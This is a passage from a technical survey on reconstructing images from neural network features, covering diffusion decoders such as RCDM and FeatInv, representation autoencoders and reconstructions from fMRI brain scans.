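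Terzi and colleagues tested features from ImageNet classifiers by training a new last layer for other tasks instead of a decoder. Robust features gave higher accuracy than standard features on photographs of house numbers (76.9% vs. 50.5%) and handwritten digits (98.0% vs. 93.9%), but lower accuracy on bird species (35.9% vs. 53.6%) and dog breeds (66.3% vs. 88.4%). The robust network apparently makes general shapes easier to use and loses some of the fine distinctions between similar animals. Like a decoder, a single new layer can only use information that is easy to extract.

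Terzi and colleagues also argue that adversarial training reduces the amount of information in the features. They use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the features respond to tiny changes in the image. For small changes of size ε, the largest effect on the features z is

max KL(p(z|x + δ) ‖ p(z|x)) ≈ (ε²/2) λ₁.

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ₁ is the features' sensitivity in the direction where they respond most. Adversarial training keeps this sensitivity small and so lowers the Fisher information. Shannon information is not useful here because it is infinite for any network that can be inverted exactly.

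Fisher information measures a network's sensitivity to patterns people can't see as well as to visible shapes. A robust network can therefore have less Fisher information than a standard one and still give better reconstructions, if the sensitivity it loses is mostly to the invisible patterns.

Research on privacy attacks supports the same conclusion. These attacks reconstruct a typical member of a training class, such as a person's face, rather than one image from its features. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust or Private?* that such attacks became feasible on robust classifiers. They explain that most images that strongly activate a class in a standard classifier look meaningless, so the attack rarely finds a recognizable one.

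Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested whether the amount of information features carry about images affects how easily the images can be reconstructed. Several defenses made reconstruction harder without lowering a standard measure of the dependence between images and features. When they reversed adversarial training, so that a classifier relied on patterns people can't see, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

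A low success rate may reflect a weak attack. Smith and colleagues raised an attack's success rate from 10.5% to 69.2% against a classifier with one of the strongest reported defenses by changing only the attack's loss and step size.

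## A diffusion decoder for self-supervised and supervised representations

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from class labels. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabeled photographs. A common recipe makes two random variations of a photograph, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colors, and trains the network to give both similar features. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) decoded such features with a diffusion model and concluded that the features still vary with these changes, although many researchers had assumed that the training makes them invariant.

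The answer depends on which layer the features come from. Training adds a few layers, called the projector, on top of the main network, called the backbone. The training loss compares outputs of the projector, but people usually discard the projector afterward because the backbone's features work better. For four self-supervised methods, a linear classifier reached 69% to 75% accuracy on ImageNet with backbone features and 61% to 65% with projector features. The backbone in these experiments is a ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 features, each averaged over all positions in the image.

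### Turning noise into an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a photograph x and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 at the first step, where the photograph is almost intact, and close to 0 at the last, where almost only noise remains. A network receives x_t and predicts the noise in it. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and goes through the steps in reverse. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise ε̂ and adds a little new noise Δ:

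x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂] + √(1 − α_t) · Δ.

Here ᾱ_t is the product of α_1 to α_t.

Bordes and his coauthors call their decoder the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM). Its network also receives the features Φ(x), and training minimizes

E ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, Φ(x))‖².

This is a squared error, like the 2015 decoder's, so the best prediction is again an average. Removing all the predicted noise from x_t at once would give the average of all images that fit both the features and the current noisy picture. At the start, the noisy picture contains almost no information, so this average is the expected pre-image, the brown apple in the earlier example. Then, by chance, the noise makes the picture slightly redder or greener. The average shifts toward that color, and later steps strengthen the shift, so an ideal decoder acts as the correct sampler from that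 example.

### How the features control the decoder

RCDM adapts an existing diffusion model for images. One layer compresses the 2,048 features to 512 numbers, which set the scale and shift of the channels in every block of the network. The logits controlled the BigGAN decoder in the same way. Bordes and colleagues also tried adding the features to the signal that encodes the current diffusion step, and saw no difference in the results.

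Diffusion models often use classifier guidance, in which the gradient of a classifier pushes the image toward a chosen class at every step. RCDM doesn't, because guidance requires a classifier retrained on noisy images, and retraining self-supervised networks that way would have taken too much compute. Omitting guidance also makes the samples easier to interpret, since guidance could add class information that the features lack. RCDM's training doesn't use labels either.

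### The rank test

To check whether the samples fit the features, Bordes and colleagues re-encoded each sample and ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how close their features were to the sample's. Ideally, the photograph that supplied the original features ranks first.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Mean rank of the original | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
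| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Class labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The first four are self-supervised methods. The reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. An average of 0.69 means the original came first for between 38% and 69% of the samples.

A rank of 1 shows that the sample's features are closer to the original's than to those of any other validation photograph, but they can still be far from the original's. Let d be the squared distance between the features of the sample and the original, and D the squared distance between those of the original and another photograph. If the sample's error is at right angles to the difference between the two photographs' features, the squared distance from the sample to the other photograph is d + D, by Pythagoras. This is more than d, so the original ranks ahead of the other photograph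 however large the error is. The features have 2,048 dimensions, so an error can lie in many directions at right angles to that difference.

Bordes and colleagues also measured some distances directly. In their examples with DINO, the samples were closer to the target than any ImageNet training photograph was. They attribute the supervised network's worse rank to its training, which gives images of the same class similar features, so that a small error can change the nearest neighbor.

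A later measurement suggests that RCDM's feature errors are substantial. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) ran RCDM on the features of a supervised ResNet-50 for 200 photographs. The average squared distance from the target features was 277 for RCDM samples and 71 for the nearest other real photograph. So for this network, the nearest other photograph usually matches the target features much better than an RCDM sample does.

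Their own decoder reached 8.6. It uses Stable Diffusion without further training. At every step, it estimates the finished image, computes that image's features and adjusts the predicted noise to bring them closer to the target. This takes about two and a half hours per image. Like DeePSiM's, this score is partly circular, but three graduate students rated the decoder's images as better matches to the originals than RCDM's. Its images also tended to keep details that RCDM lost, such as the red parts of a tarantula's legs or the dish and bottles on a table. The supervised features probably contained those details.

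### What the backbone keeps and the projector drops

Bordes and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each set of features and applied the resampling rule. Samples from self-supervised backbone features varied little, with even the animal's pose and size staying the same, while samples from projector features varied much more. The projector computes its output from the backbone's features, so that output can't contain more information about the image than those features do. How much information the projector loses is uncertain, because some of the variation may come from the decoder.

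They then altered a photograph by shifting it vertically, zooming in or out, removing the color or changing it, and decoded the features of each version:

- With backbone features from DINO and SimCLR, the samples followed the changes in object size, the removal of color and the colors of the background. They did not follow the vertical shift.
- With projector features, the samples still seemed to reflect object size but no longer showed whether the photograph was gray or what color the background was.
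- Barlow Twins was an exception, because its projector kept nearly as much as its backbone and mainly lost color changes.

Averaging over positions already removes much of the information about where an object is, so the insensitivity to vertical shifts does not necessarily come from self-supervised training.

Another experiment shows that RCDM can reveal when a backbone's features lack information. Bordes and colleagues trained a network with the self-supervised method VICReg, using cropping as the only augmentation. A linear classifier on its features reached 95% accuracy on the training photographs but only about 20% on new ones. The decoded samples matched the original's colors but not its shapes. For a photograph of a guitar, for example, the decoder produced other things in the guitar's colors. RCDM had learned from the same kind of photographs as before, so its prior evidently doesn't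 restore the right shape when the features lack it.

The result also agrees with *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR and reports that color distribution alone is enough to tell that two crops come from the same photograph. A network trained only on crops can therefore solve its training task without learning shapes.

### Tests of the same invariances without a decoder

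The SimCLR study compared the two layers a year before RCDM. It trained small networks to predict from each layer's features how an image had been altered. SimCLR itself had been trained to give the altered and unaltered versions similar outputs.

| Question | Guessing | Backbone | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color or grayscale? | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotated by which of four angles? | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
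| With or without added noise? | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered? | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

This confirms the main finding without any image prior. It also contradicts the RCDM results on one point, because the projector's output still revealed whether an image was in color. The two projectors may differ, or RCDM's images may not show a weak signal that a network trained only to detect color can pick up.

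Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about invariance. They compared the features of 1,000 photographs before and after various changes, using a ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method MoCo-v2. Removing color left a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for a supervised network. When they changed the hue, the similarities were 0.93 and 0.64. They conclude that self-supervised networks do learn invariance to the variations used in training. But for random crops, the similarity was only 0.19, about the same as for the supervised network.

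The two studies are compatible if invariance is a matter of degree. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees between the feature vectors, which can be enough for a decoder to tell a gray photograph from a colored one. So self-supervised features can contain color even though they respond to it less than supervised features do. According to *Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector* (2023), the backbone also tends to lose information about the variations, and training a network to ignore color can make it worse at recognizing flowers.

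Later theoretical work explains why most of the loss occurs in the projector. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* that a good projector filters out whatever the training task doesn't need, which lets the backbone keep it. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) proves that the projector removes differences in the directions in which the training variations move an image. *Guillotine Regularization* (2022) reports an experiment in which training paired different photographs of the same class instead of two versions of one photograph. The backbone then lost its advantage on several tasks, so this advantage apparently depends on how much the training task differs from the later use.

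### Earth decoded from three networks

Supervised features gave samples with more varied backgrounds and styles than self-supervised features did. Bordes and colleagues conclude that supervised networks discard much of this detail, which is plausible because the label rarely depends on it. But their evidence is weakest for supervised features, because RCDM matched those worst and Shirahama and colleagues recovered objects from such features that RCDM had missed. Some of the variation must therefore come from decoder error.

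One comparison uses a NASA photograph of Earth, which is quite unlike the ImageNet photographs RCDM was trained on. Bordes and colleagues decoded it from the features of three ResNet-50s: one with random weights, one trained on labels and one trained with DINO. They take the samples from the label-trained network as a clear sign that it ignores the background, whereas DINO's samples shared more features with the original. When they used the untrained network of *Deep Image Prior* as the decoder instead, the images had lower quality and the difference in background was harder to see.

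The random network is a useful control because it has the same architecture but is untrained. If its features produced an equally good image of the Earth, the quality of DINO's samples would not be evidence about DINO's training. However, the control doesn't show what the decoder would produce without any information, because random features still depend on the image. Ericsson and Gouk found that changing an image's hue reduced the similarity of an untrained ResNet-50's features to 0.60, so these features respond to color.

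RCDM can also fail on unfamiliar images when the features are adequate. It had trouble with the colored maps from Cityscapes, which mark the roads, cars and other parts of street scenes. Bordes and colleagues left DINO unchanged, trained a new RCDM on such maps and got almost exact reconstructions, which showed that the features had contained the necessary information but the first decoder couldn't use it.

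### Adversarial examples

Bordes and colleagues repeated Rombach and colleagues' experiment with attacked images. They changed a photograph of a dog slightly so that a classifier would label it a lion. RCDM then generated a lion from the supervised network's features, even when the change was invisible, but it kept generating dogs from the features of SimCLR and SwAV until the change became visible. Bordes and colleagues suggest that self-supervised features are more robust to such attacks.

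Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, found the reverse in a larger test. Under a weak attack on ImageNet photographs, a supervised ResNet-50 lost 50% of its accuracy, while the self-supervised SimCLR and SwAV lost 65% and 69%. Only BYOL, also self-supervised, lost slightly less than the supervised network, at 47%. They argue that SimCLR's training pushes all photographs apart, even those of the same class, which leaves many close to a class boundary.

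The disagreement may come partly from what counts as a failure. Gupta and colleagues count every wrong label, whereas Bordes and colleagues point out that the attacked dog was sometimes labelled as another breed, which still looks like a robust result in a decoded picture. The pictures show how far the features' content moved for a few images, but Gupta and colleagues' figures are much better evidence of how often an attack succeeds.

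### Details that were never in the picture

RCDM has also revealed details that are in the features but not in the input image. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) cropped a training photograph to show only water and gave the crop to a self-supervised network. The reconstruction showed a black swan, which was in the rest of the photograph. The network had apparently memorized which bird appeared with that patch of water.

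Meehan and colleagues trained the decoder on a separate set of images, so it could not have memorized the swan photograph. To decode the patch, they found the images in that set whose projector features were closest to the patch's, averaged those images' backbone features and passed the average to RCDM.

The bird could still have been a good guess, since waterbirds often appear with water. To rule this out, the researchers trained a second network in the same way on different photographs. If both networks lead to the right object, it can probably be inferred from the background, but if only the network trained on the photograph does, that network has probably memorized the photograph. By this test, VICReg had memorized at least 10% of its training photographs after 1,000 passes through the data.

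### Hidden parts of a picture in I-JEPA

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, a model trained without color changes or similar variations of its training images. Given part of a photograph, it predicts the features of hidden blocks. The researchers averaged these predictions over all positions and trained an RCDM on the result. Across samples, the hidden part of a bird or a car appeared in the correct pose, while the fine details and the background varied. They conclude that the predictions leave out those details. But the averaging had already removed the explicit layout, so it may account for some of the variation.

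They also decoded the features of whole images and compared I-JEPA with MSN, which does train for invariance to such variations. MSN's samples varied more in the pose, size and number of objects. A test without a decoder also suggests that I-JEPA keeps more spatial information than methods trained for such invariance. A linear classifier predicted distances in simple scenes with 72.4% accuracy from I-JEPA's features, compared with 53.4% from DINO's and 62.8% from those of iBOT, a related method. I-JEPA and DINO performed about equally well at counting objects.

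In these pictures, the features stay fixed and the decoder's noise changes. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) reverses this. Its network can make several predictions for the same hidden region, and the researchers decode them with the same noise, so any difference between the pictures must come from the predictions.

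## Diffusion decoders conditioned on spatial feature maps

RCDM works from ResNet-50 features averaged over all positions in the image, so much of the layout in its output is guesswork. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead conditions a diffusion model on the last feature map before pooling, which keeps separate features for each position. For ResNet-50 and a 224 × 224 pixel image, this map is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, or 100,352 in total. Pooling would reduce them to 2,048.

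FeatInv aims for a right inverse. It should return a natural-looking image that has the original's features, even if the pixels differ.

### A ControlNet on a frozen diffusion model

FeatInv builds on MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates images of 256 × 256 pixels. MiniSD's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only a ControlNet, an additional network that lets a grid of numbers steer the generator. The ControlNet contains trainable copies of MiniSD's blocks. Where a frozen block turns its input u into F(u), the combined model computes

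F(u) + Z(F′(u, c)).

Here F′ is the trainable copy, c is the encoded feature map, and Z is a convolutional layer whose weights start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, so training starts from a model that already generates good images. The loss is the squared error of the predicted noise, as in RCDM.

FeatInv computes c by enlarging the feature map to 32 × 32 positions with interpolation, then reducing it to 320 channels with a small convolutional network. So features from the top left of the photograph affect the top left of the generated image. Each classifier needs its own ControlNet, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two GPUs.

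MiniSD also expects a text prompt. FeatInv always uses the same one, "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". The prompt can't reveal anything about a particular photograph, but it does favor polished pictures. The guidance scale s sets how strongly. In its usual form, guidance replaces the predicted noise with

ε̂(x_t, φ) + s · [ε̂(x_t, φ, prompt) − ε̂(x_t, φ)].

At s = 1, this is just the prediction with the prompt. A larger s exaggerates the prompt's effect, and the samples then come roughly from a distribution proportional to

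p(x|φ) · p(prompt|x, φ)^s.

This differs from p(x|φ), so the variety among guided samples is a poor measure of what the features leave open.

Neukirch and colleagues chose the guidance scales that gave the best FID: 1.75 for spatial features and 8 for pooled ones. With spatial features, higher scales oversaturated the colors and distorted shapes. With pooled features, the decoder needed strong guidance to produce natural-looking images, so the generic prompt contributes much more to those images.

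### The test on 10,000 images

Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed ten validation photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used three classifiers: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), and SwinV2 (a vision transformer). They then re-encoded the reconstructions.

Cosine similarity in the table is the median over positions in the feature map. Class agreement is the share of reconstructions for which the classifier's top five predictions include the class it predicted for the original. The share for the top prediction alone is in parentheses.

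| Classifier | Features | Cosine similarity | Class agreement | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Spatial | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Spatial | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Spatial | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Pooled | 0.09 | 47% (22%) | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled | 0.18 | 42% (18%) | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Pooled | 0.14 | 47% (23%) | 36.2 |

With spatial features, the reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 looked much like the originals, including their colors and many fine details. Those from ResNet-50 had the right composition, but their colors and textures were less accurate. Neither ConvNeXt nor SwinV2 had been trained to reconstruct images.

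The feature match is still far from exact. A cosine similarity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 52 degrees. For two vectors of equal length, the difference between them at that angle is 88% as long as either vector.

Class agreement is a weak test of a reconstruction, because a picture of a different toucan would pass as easily as a picture of the right one. As a baseline, the researchers had MiniSD generate images from class names, without any features. ResNet-50's top-5 agreement with the intended class was 89% on these images, and its top-1 agreement was 68%. Both figures are slightly higher than for the reconstructions from its own features. For SwinV2, the baseline was 93% top-5 and 72% top-1, and using its features improved top-1 agreement by only nine points.

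Neukirch and colleagues attribute the gap between ResNet-50 and the newer networks mainly to the features themselves. Their control suggests that architecture isn't the whole explanation. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe reached a similarity of 0.50, about halfway between the original ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 were also trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

Reconstruction quality also depends on the decoder. When the researchers replaced the part of the decoder that encodes SwinV2's feature map with one that can use information from any position, similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and top-1 agreement fell from 81% to 55%, even though the features were the same.

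### Why pooled features did so badly

Bordes and colleagues also gave their decoder, RCDM, pooled features. When they re-encoded RCDM's samples, the original photograph nearly always ranked first among 50,000. This finding and the pooled results can both be correct, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies differ in what they measured, which networks they inverted and how they trained the decoder.

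Ranking first doesn't require a close feature match. FeatInv measures that match directly with a similarity score that compares features position by position, even when the decoder received only their average. Suppose an image has two positions, with features (1, 0) for a dog on the left and (0, 1) for grass on the right. In the mirror image, the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but the similarity at each position is 0. A decoder given only the average can't tell the two images apart, so part of its low score is unavoidable.

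RCDM's best ranks also came from self-supervised networks. It did worse with the label-trained ResNet-50, and all three of FeatInv's classifiers were trained on labels. RCDM also trains the whole diffusion model to use the pooled features, whereas FeatInv copies them to every position of a ControlNet designed for spatial input.

That last difference probably matters a lot, because the pooled features contained more information than FeatInv recovered. ResNet-50 computes its logits from the pooled features alone, so any image with exactly the same pooled features would get the same class as the original. Only 22% of the reconstructions did. Teterwak and colleagues had reached 49.3% for correctly classified photographs with the logits of a larger ResNet, although logits can't contain more information than the pooled features they are computed from. Their test was smaller and used lower-resolution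 images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the comparison of spatial and pooled features in *FeatInv* overstates how much information pooling removes.

### Images from one network shown to another

Neukirch and colleagues also showed each set of reconstructions to all three classifiers. The table gives class agreement in the same form as before.

| Judged by | Decoded from ResNet-50 | Decoded from ConvNeXt | Decoded from SwinV2 |
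|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87% (63%) | 92% (72%) | 94% (77%) |
| ConvNeXt | 85% (60%) | 94% (76%) | 95% (79%) |
| SwinV2 | 87% (65%) | 95% (80%) | 95% (81%) |

Agreement hardly drops when a different network evaluates the reconstructions, so they don't depend on the quirks of one classifier. Pixel optimization, by contrast, often produces images that only the inverted network recognizes.

ResNet-50's prediction matches its original one more often for images decoded from SwinV2's features (77%) than for those decoded from its own (63%). ResNet-50's own features completely determine its prediction, so the 37% that don't match must be due to the decoder. SwinV2's features may be easier for the decoder to use, or they may describe the photograph in more detail, so that any classifier makes the same prediction for the reconstruction as for the original. Either way, these percentages can't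 be used to rank networks by how much information their features contain.

A later comparison confirms that FeatInv leaves information unused. Perera and colleagues retrained it alongside their own decoder on five recent networks. FeatInv's images scored best on MUSIQ, which rates image quality without reference to an original. But their LPIPS distance from the originals was roughly twice that of the other decoder's images (0.346 compared with 0.171 for ConvNeXt). Both decoders had the same features, so FeatInv got some details wrong even though the features contained the information needed to get them right.

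The same study shows that a diffusion decoder can hide a loss of information. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's features so heavily that the LPIPS distance of their own reconstructions doubled to 0.353 and PSNR fell from 20.8 to 16.8 decibels. Yet FID rose only from 4.2 to 10.3, which is still low, and ConvNeXt lost just 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. The decoder filled in the missing detail with realistic substitutes, so a viewer who saw only the reconstructions would have little reason to suspect the loss.

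### Artworks and weakened concepts

Neukirch and colleagues tested their decoder out of distribution on ConvNeXt features of artworks from the BAID dataset. The content remained recognizable, but the style differed from the original's more than it did for photographs. This result rests on a few examples. ConvNeXt's features may not record artistic style well, or the ControlNet, which was trained only on ImageNet, may have translated unfamiliar features into a familiar style. Bordes and colleagues had faced the same two explanations with street maps and separated them by training a new decoder on such maps. The same test would work here.

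The researchers also used FeatInv to find out what a direction in feature space represents. They first split each feature vector into parts,

φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … ,

where each part lies in its own subspace, called a concept. An existing method finds the subspaces without labels, so their meaning is unknown at first. To interpret one, they reduce its part to 25% of its size and decode both the original and the changed feature map from the same random noise. They repeat this with five noise seeds and take the median difference at each pixel.

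For photographs of indigo buntings, small blue birds, ConvNeXt's features split into three concepts. Weakening one mainly changed the sky, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves. Both images in a pair start from the same noise, so any difference between them must come from the changed features. Taking the median across seeds removes changes that occur with only a few of them.

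The sharp outlines in these difference maps still come from the decoder, since the feature map has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. The decoder also determines what appears in place of a weakened concept. The study doesn't include a control that weakens a random direction by the same amount, so it doesn't show how much of the picture would change anyway.

Altered features may also not correspond to any real image. Strengthening a concept worked less well than weakening it, perhaps because the feature vectors became longer than any in the training data. When Neukirch and colleagues mixed the feature maps of two photographs, the reconstruction usually matched the target worst at equal weights. Some mixtures still made sense, such as the bird from one photograph in the landscape from the other. The researchers acknowledge that they need a way to detect feature maps outside the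 decoder's range.

### Color as a direction in SigLIP2's features

Allakhverdov and colleagues also edited features, but their decoder relies less on a prior. It has no diffusion model, and they trained it on 115,000 photographs using only squared error, so it tends to blur whatever it can't recover from the features.

SigLIP and SigLIP2 have the same architecture, but SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and give consistent features to different views. At all four image sizes tested, reconstructions from SigLIP2's features were closer to the originals, as measured by both CLIP and SigLIP2 features. Training that involves the content of the image more directly apparently preserves more detail. The two networks were also trained on different selections of images, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

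The number of features didn't limit reconstruction, since for an image of 224 × 224 pixels both networks output 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has color values.

Their most interesting result concerns the matrix Q that swaps red and blue in the reconstruction. The same Q acts on the feature vector at every position. The researchers required it to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, and to undo itself when applied twice:

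QᵀQ = I, QQ = I.

The second condition holds for the color swap itself, since swapping twice restores the image. A matrix with both properties leaves some directions unchanged and reverses all the others. Likewise, swapping a single pixel's red and blue values (r, b) leaves their sum r + b unchanged and flips the sign of their difference r − b. If SigLIP2's features represent color in a similar way, some directions should encode what red and blue have in common, and others the difference between them.

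To check whether the two conditions had forced this pattern onto the features, the researchers also fitted a matrix with no conditions. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches particular directions, still lay mostly near 1 and −1, so the pattern comes from the features.

The decoder's prior can't explain the swapped colors either. The decoder learned only from ordinary photographs, and the researchers fitted Q without using it. A decoder that relied on typical colors would have tended to produce those instead. As with Dosovitskiy and Brox's blue apple, the unusual colors are the best evidence that the features contain them.

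In a third edit, Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a matrix that turns the features of grayscale photographs into those of the color versions. On new grayscale photographs, it gave skin, grass, trees and sky plausible colors, and it worked best for things that nearly always have the same color. This edit is easier to misread than the others because the colors are hallucinated detail, as in the HOG reconstructions of 2015, except that here the matrix adds them before the decoder receives the features. An edit to the features can therefore introduce a prior, as the decoder can.

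### Guiding diffusion to match the features

The training-free method of Shirahama and colleagues combines Mahendran and Vedaldi's search for matching features with the learned prior of Stable Diffusion. If x̂ is the current estimate of the finished image, the adjusted noise prediction is

ε̂′ = ε̂ + w ∇‖Φ(x̂) − φ‖².

The gradient shows how changing the current noisy image affects the feature error, and w sets the size of the correction. After each step, the method adds noise back and repeats the step. It does this 1,000 times for each of the first five steps and eight times for each later one. The early steps get more repetitions because they determine the layout.

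The earlier comparison with RCDM used the pooled features of ResNet-50. Images from this method matched those features far more closely than the nearest other photograph did. Natural-looking images with nearly the right pooled features therefore exist, although neither RCDM nor FeatInv's pooled version produced them.

The match was even closer with CLIP's image encoder. In a repeat run, the average squared distance was about 0.06 for photographs from COCO and 0.09 for those from ImageNet, compared with about 1.3 and 1.2 for the nearest other photographs. People could recognize the main objects in about 90% of the images, but the average rating for quality and resemblance was only about 2.5 out of 4. One wolf had a badly distorted body, and a gray fox was unrecognizable despite its very close feature match.

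The researchers suggest that CLIP may be largely insensitive to anatomy. The search could also be the cause. Like the 2014 method, it follows the gradient of the network it inverts and can end up at an unnatural image that has the right features. It also returns the image with the lowest feature error from the whole run, even if a later one looks better. Re-encoding the wolf with a different network would help distinguish these explanations.

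The feature error can at least show when a target is unrealistic, a kind of check that FeatInv lacks. CLIP also turns captions into features, and when Shirahama and colleagues tried to decode these, the error, measured as average squared distance, was 66. It was still 2.5, far above the error for real photographs, after they rescaled the caption features to the typical length of image features. Making an image's features 20% longer or shorter did not cause this failure. They conclude that no real images have features close to those of captions.

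### Representation autoencoders

Most of the newest decoders of this kind are built to generate images rather than to study features. In a representation autoencoder, a diffusion model generates a feature map, and a decoder turns it into a picture. The decoder must first learn to invert the features of real photographs, so its reconstructions also show how much image detail the features contain.

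In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the features of three frozen networks, DINOv2, SigLIP2 and MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images). Each decoder is a vision transformer that doesn't use diffusion. It is trained with a combination of pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss, similar to DeePSiM's three losses. For comparison, they used SD-VAE, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was trained specifically to compress and reconstruct images.

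Zheng and colleagues measured quality by reconstruction FID, which compares a set of reconstructions with the set of originals. All three networks beat SD-VAE's score of 0.62, with 0.16 for MAE, 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.53 for SigLIP2. The researchers conclude that features trained for meaning rather than reconstruction still contain enough low-level detail to restore an image.

FID doesn't check whether each reconstruction matches its own original, however. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) reports both kinds of measure, and lower is better for each:

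| Source of the features | Reconstruction FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 0.255 |

DINOv2 has a better FID than SD-VAE, but its reconstructions are nearly twice as far from the originals. The decoder evidently replaces some lost detail with realistic detail that wasn't in the original image. *RAE-AR* (2026) found the same pattern using PSNR and SSIM, and its DINOv2 reconstructions were prone to severe color shifts. MAE was again the exception, probably because it was trained to reconstruct pixels.

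Much of the detail missing from the last layer is still available earlier in the network. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds up the outputs of the last K layers of DINOv3. The sum is the same size as one layer's output, so the decoder's input is no larger. Using 23 of the 24 layers instead of only the last raised PSNR from 18.9 to 27.0 decibels. The typical pixel error fell from about 29 to 11 on a scale of 0 to 255, and reconstruction FID improved from 0.60 to 0.18. A linear classifier was about equally accurate on both versions (85.4% and 85.2%).

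*DecQ* (2026) obtained a smaller gain with DINOv2, from 19.1 to 22.8 decibels, by adding eight vectors that collect detail from intermediate layers. According to *IDEAL* (2026), deep features of such networks are relatively insensitive to color, texture and local structure.

The last layer may still contain some of this detail in a form that is hard to decode. When Zheng and colleagues enlarged their decoder, reconstruction FID improved from 0.58 to 0.50 with the first increase in size, but only to 0.49 with the next. This suggests decoder size wasn't the main limit, though FID is a poor measure of this detail.

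How features represent detail also affects how easily a generator can produce them. Adding features from early layers sharpens reconstructions but had seemed to make generated images worse. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) removed much of this loss in image quality by keeping the information fixed and changing only the form in which the generator handles it.

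*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) designs its model around the loss of detail in deeper layers. The model starts from deep features and works backward through the network, generating the features of each earlier stage. It samples these features because many earlier feature maps could have produced the same later one. Only the final step to pixels uses a deterministic decoder, which starts from a shallow layer that still contains most of the image's detail.

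## Measuring how much the prior adds, with brain recordings as the test case

Diffusion decoders can also turn brain scans into pictures. A volunteer looks at photographs in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A generator then uses these measurements to draw what the volunteer saw. The signal is noisy, and even the largest studies have only tens of thousands of recordings per person, so if the result looks like a sharp photograph, much of the detail probably comes from the generator's prior. Brain-imaging researchers therefore had good reason to measure the prior's contribution directly, and some of their tests go further than those for classifier features.

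### From voxels to features to a picture

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) divides these systems into a translator and a generator. The translator, usually a linear regression, uses the scan to predict the features a neural network would compute for the photograph. The generator turns the predicted features into an image, as a decoder does with classifier features. Researchers can replace the input to either stage and see what changes.

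Shirakawa and colleagues tested two systems built on text-to-image diffusion models. StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, predicts Stable Diffusion's autoencoder features and the CLIP features of the photograph's captions. Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen, predicts the features of a different autoencoder, VDVAE, and the CLIP features of both the photograph and its captions. Both systems make a rough image from the autoencoder features, and a diffusion model then reworks that image to fit the CLIP features.

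They compared these systems with iCNN, an older method closer to classifier inversion. iCNN predicts VGG19 features from the scan, then searches for an image with those features, using Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 generator as the prior.

### Simple shapes that came back as scenes

Most of the recent systems use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which volunteers looked at everyday photographs from COCO. Both diffusion systems captured the content of its test photographs, and Brain-Diffuser also got most of the layout right. Shirakawa and colleagues then trained and tested the systems on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. The reconstructed pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate.

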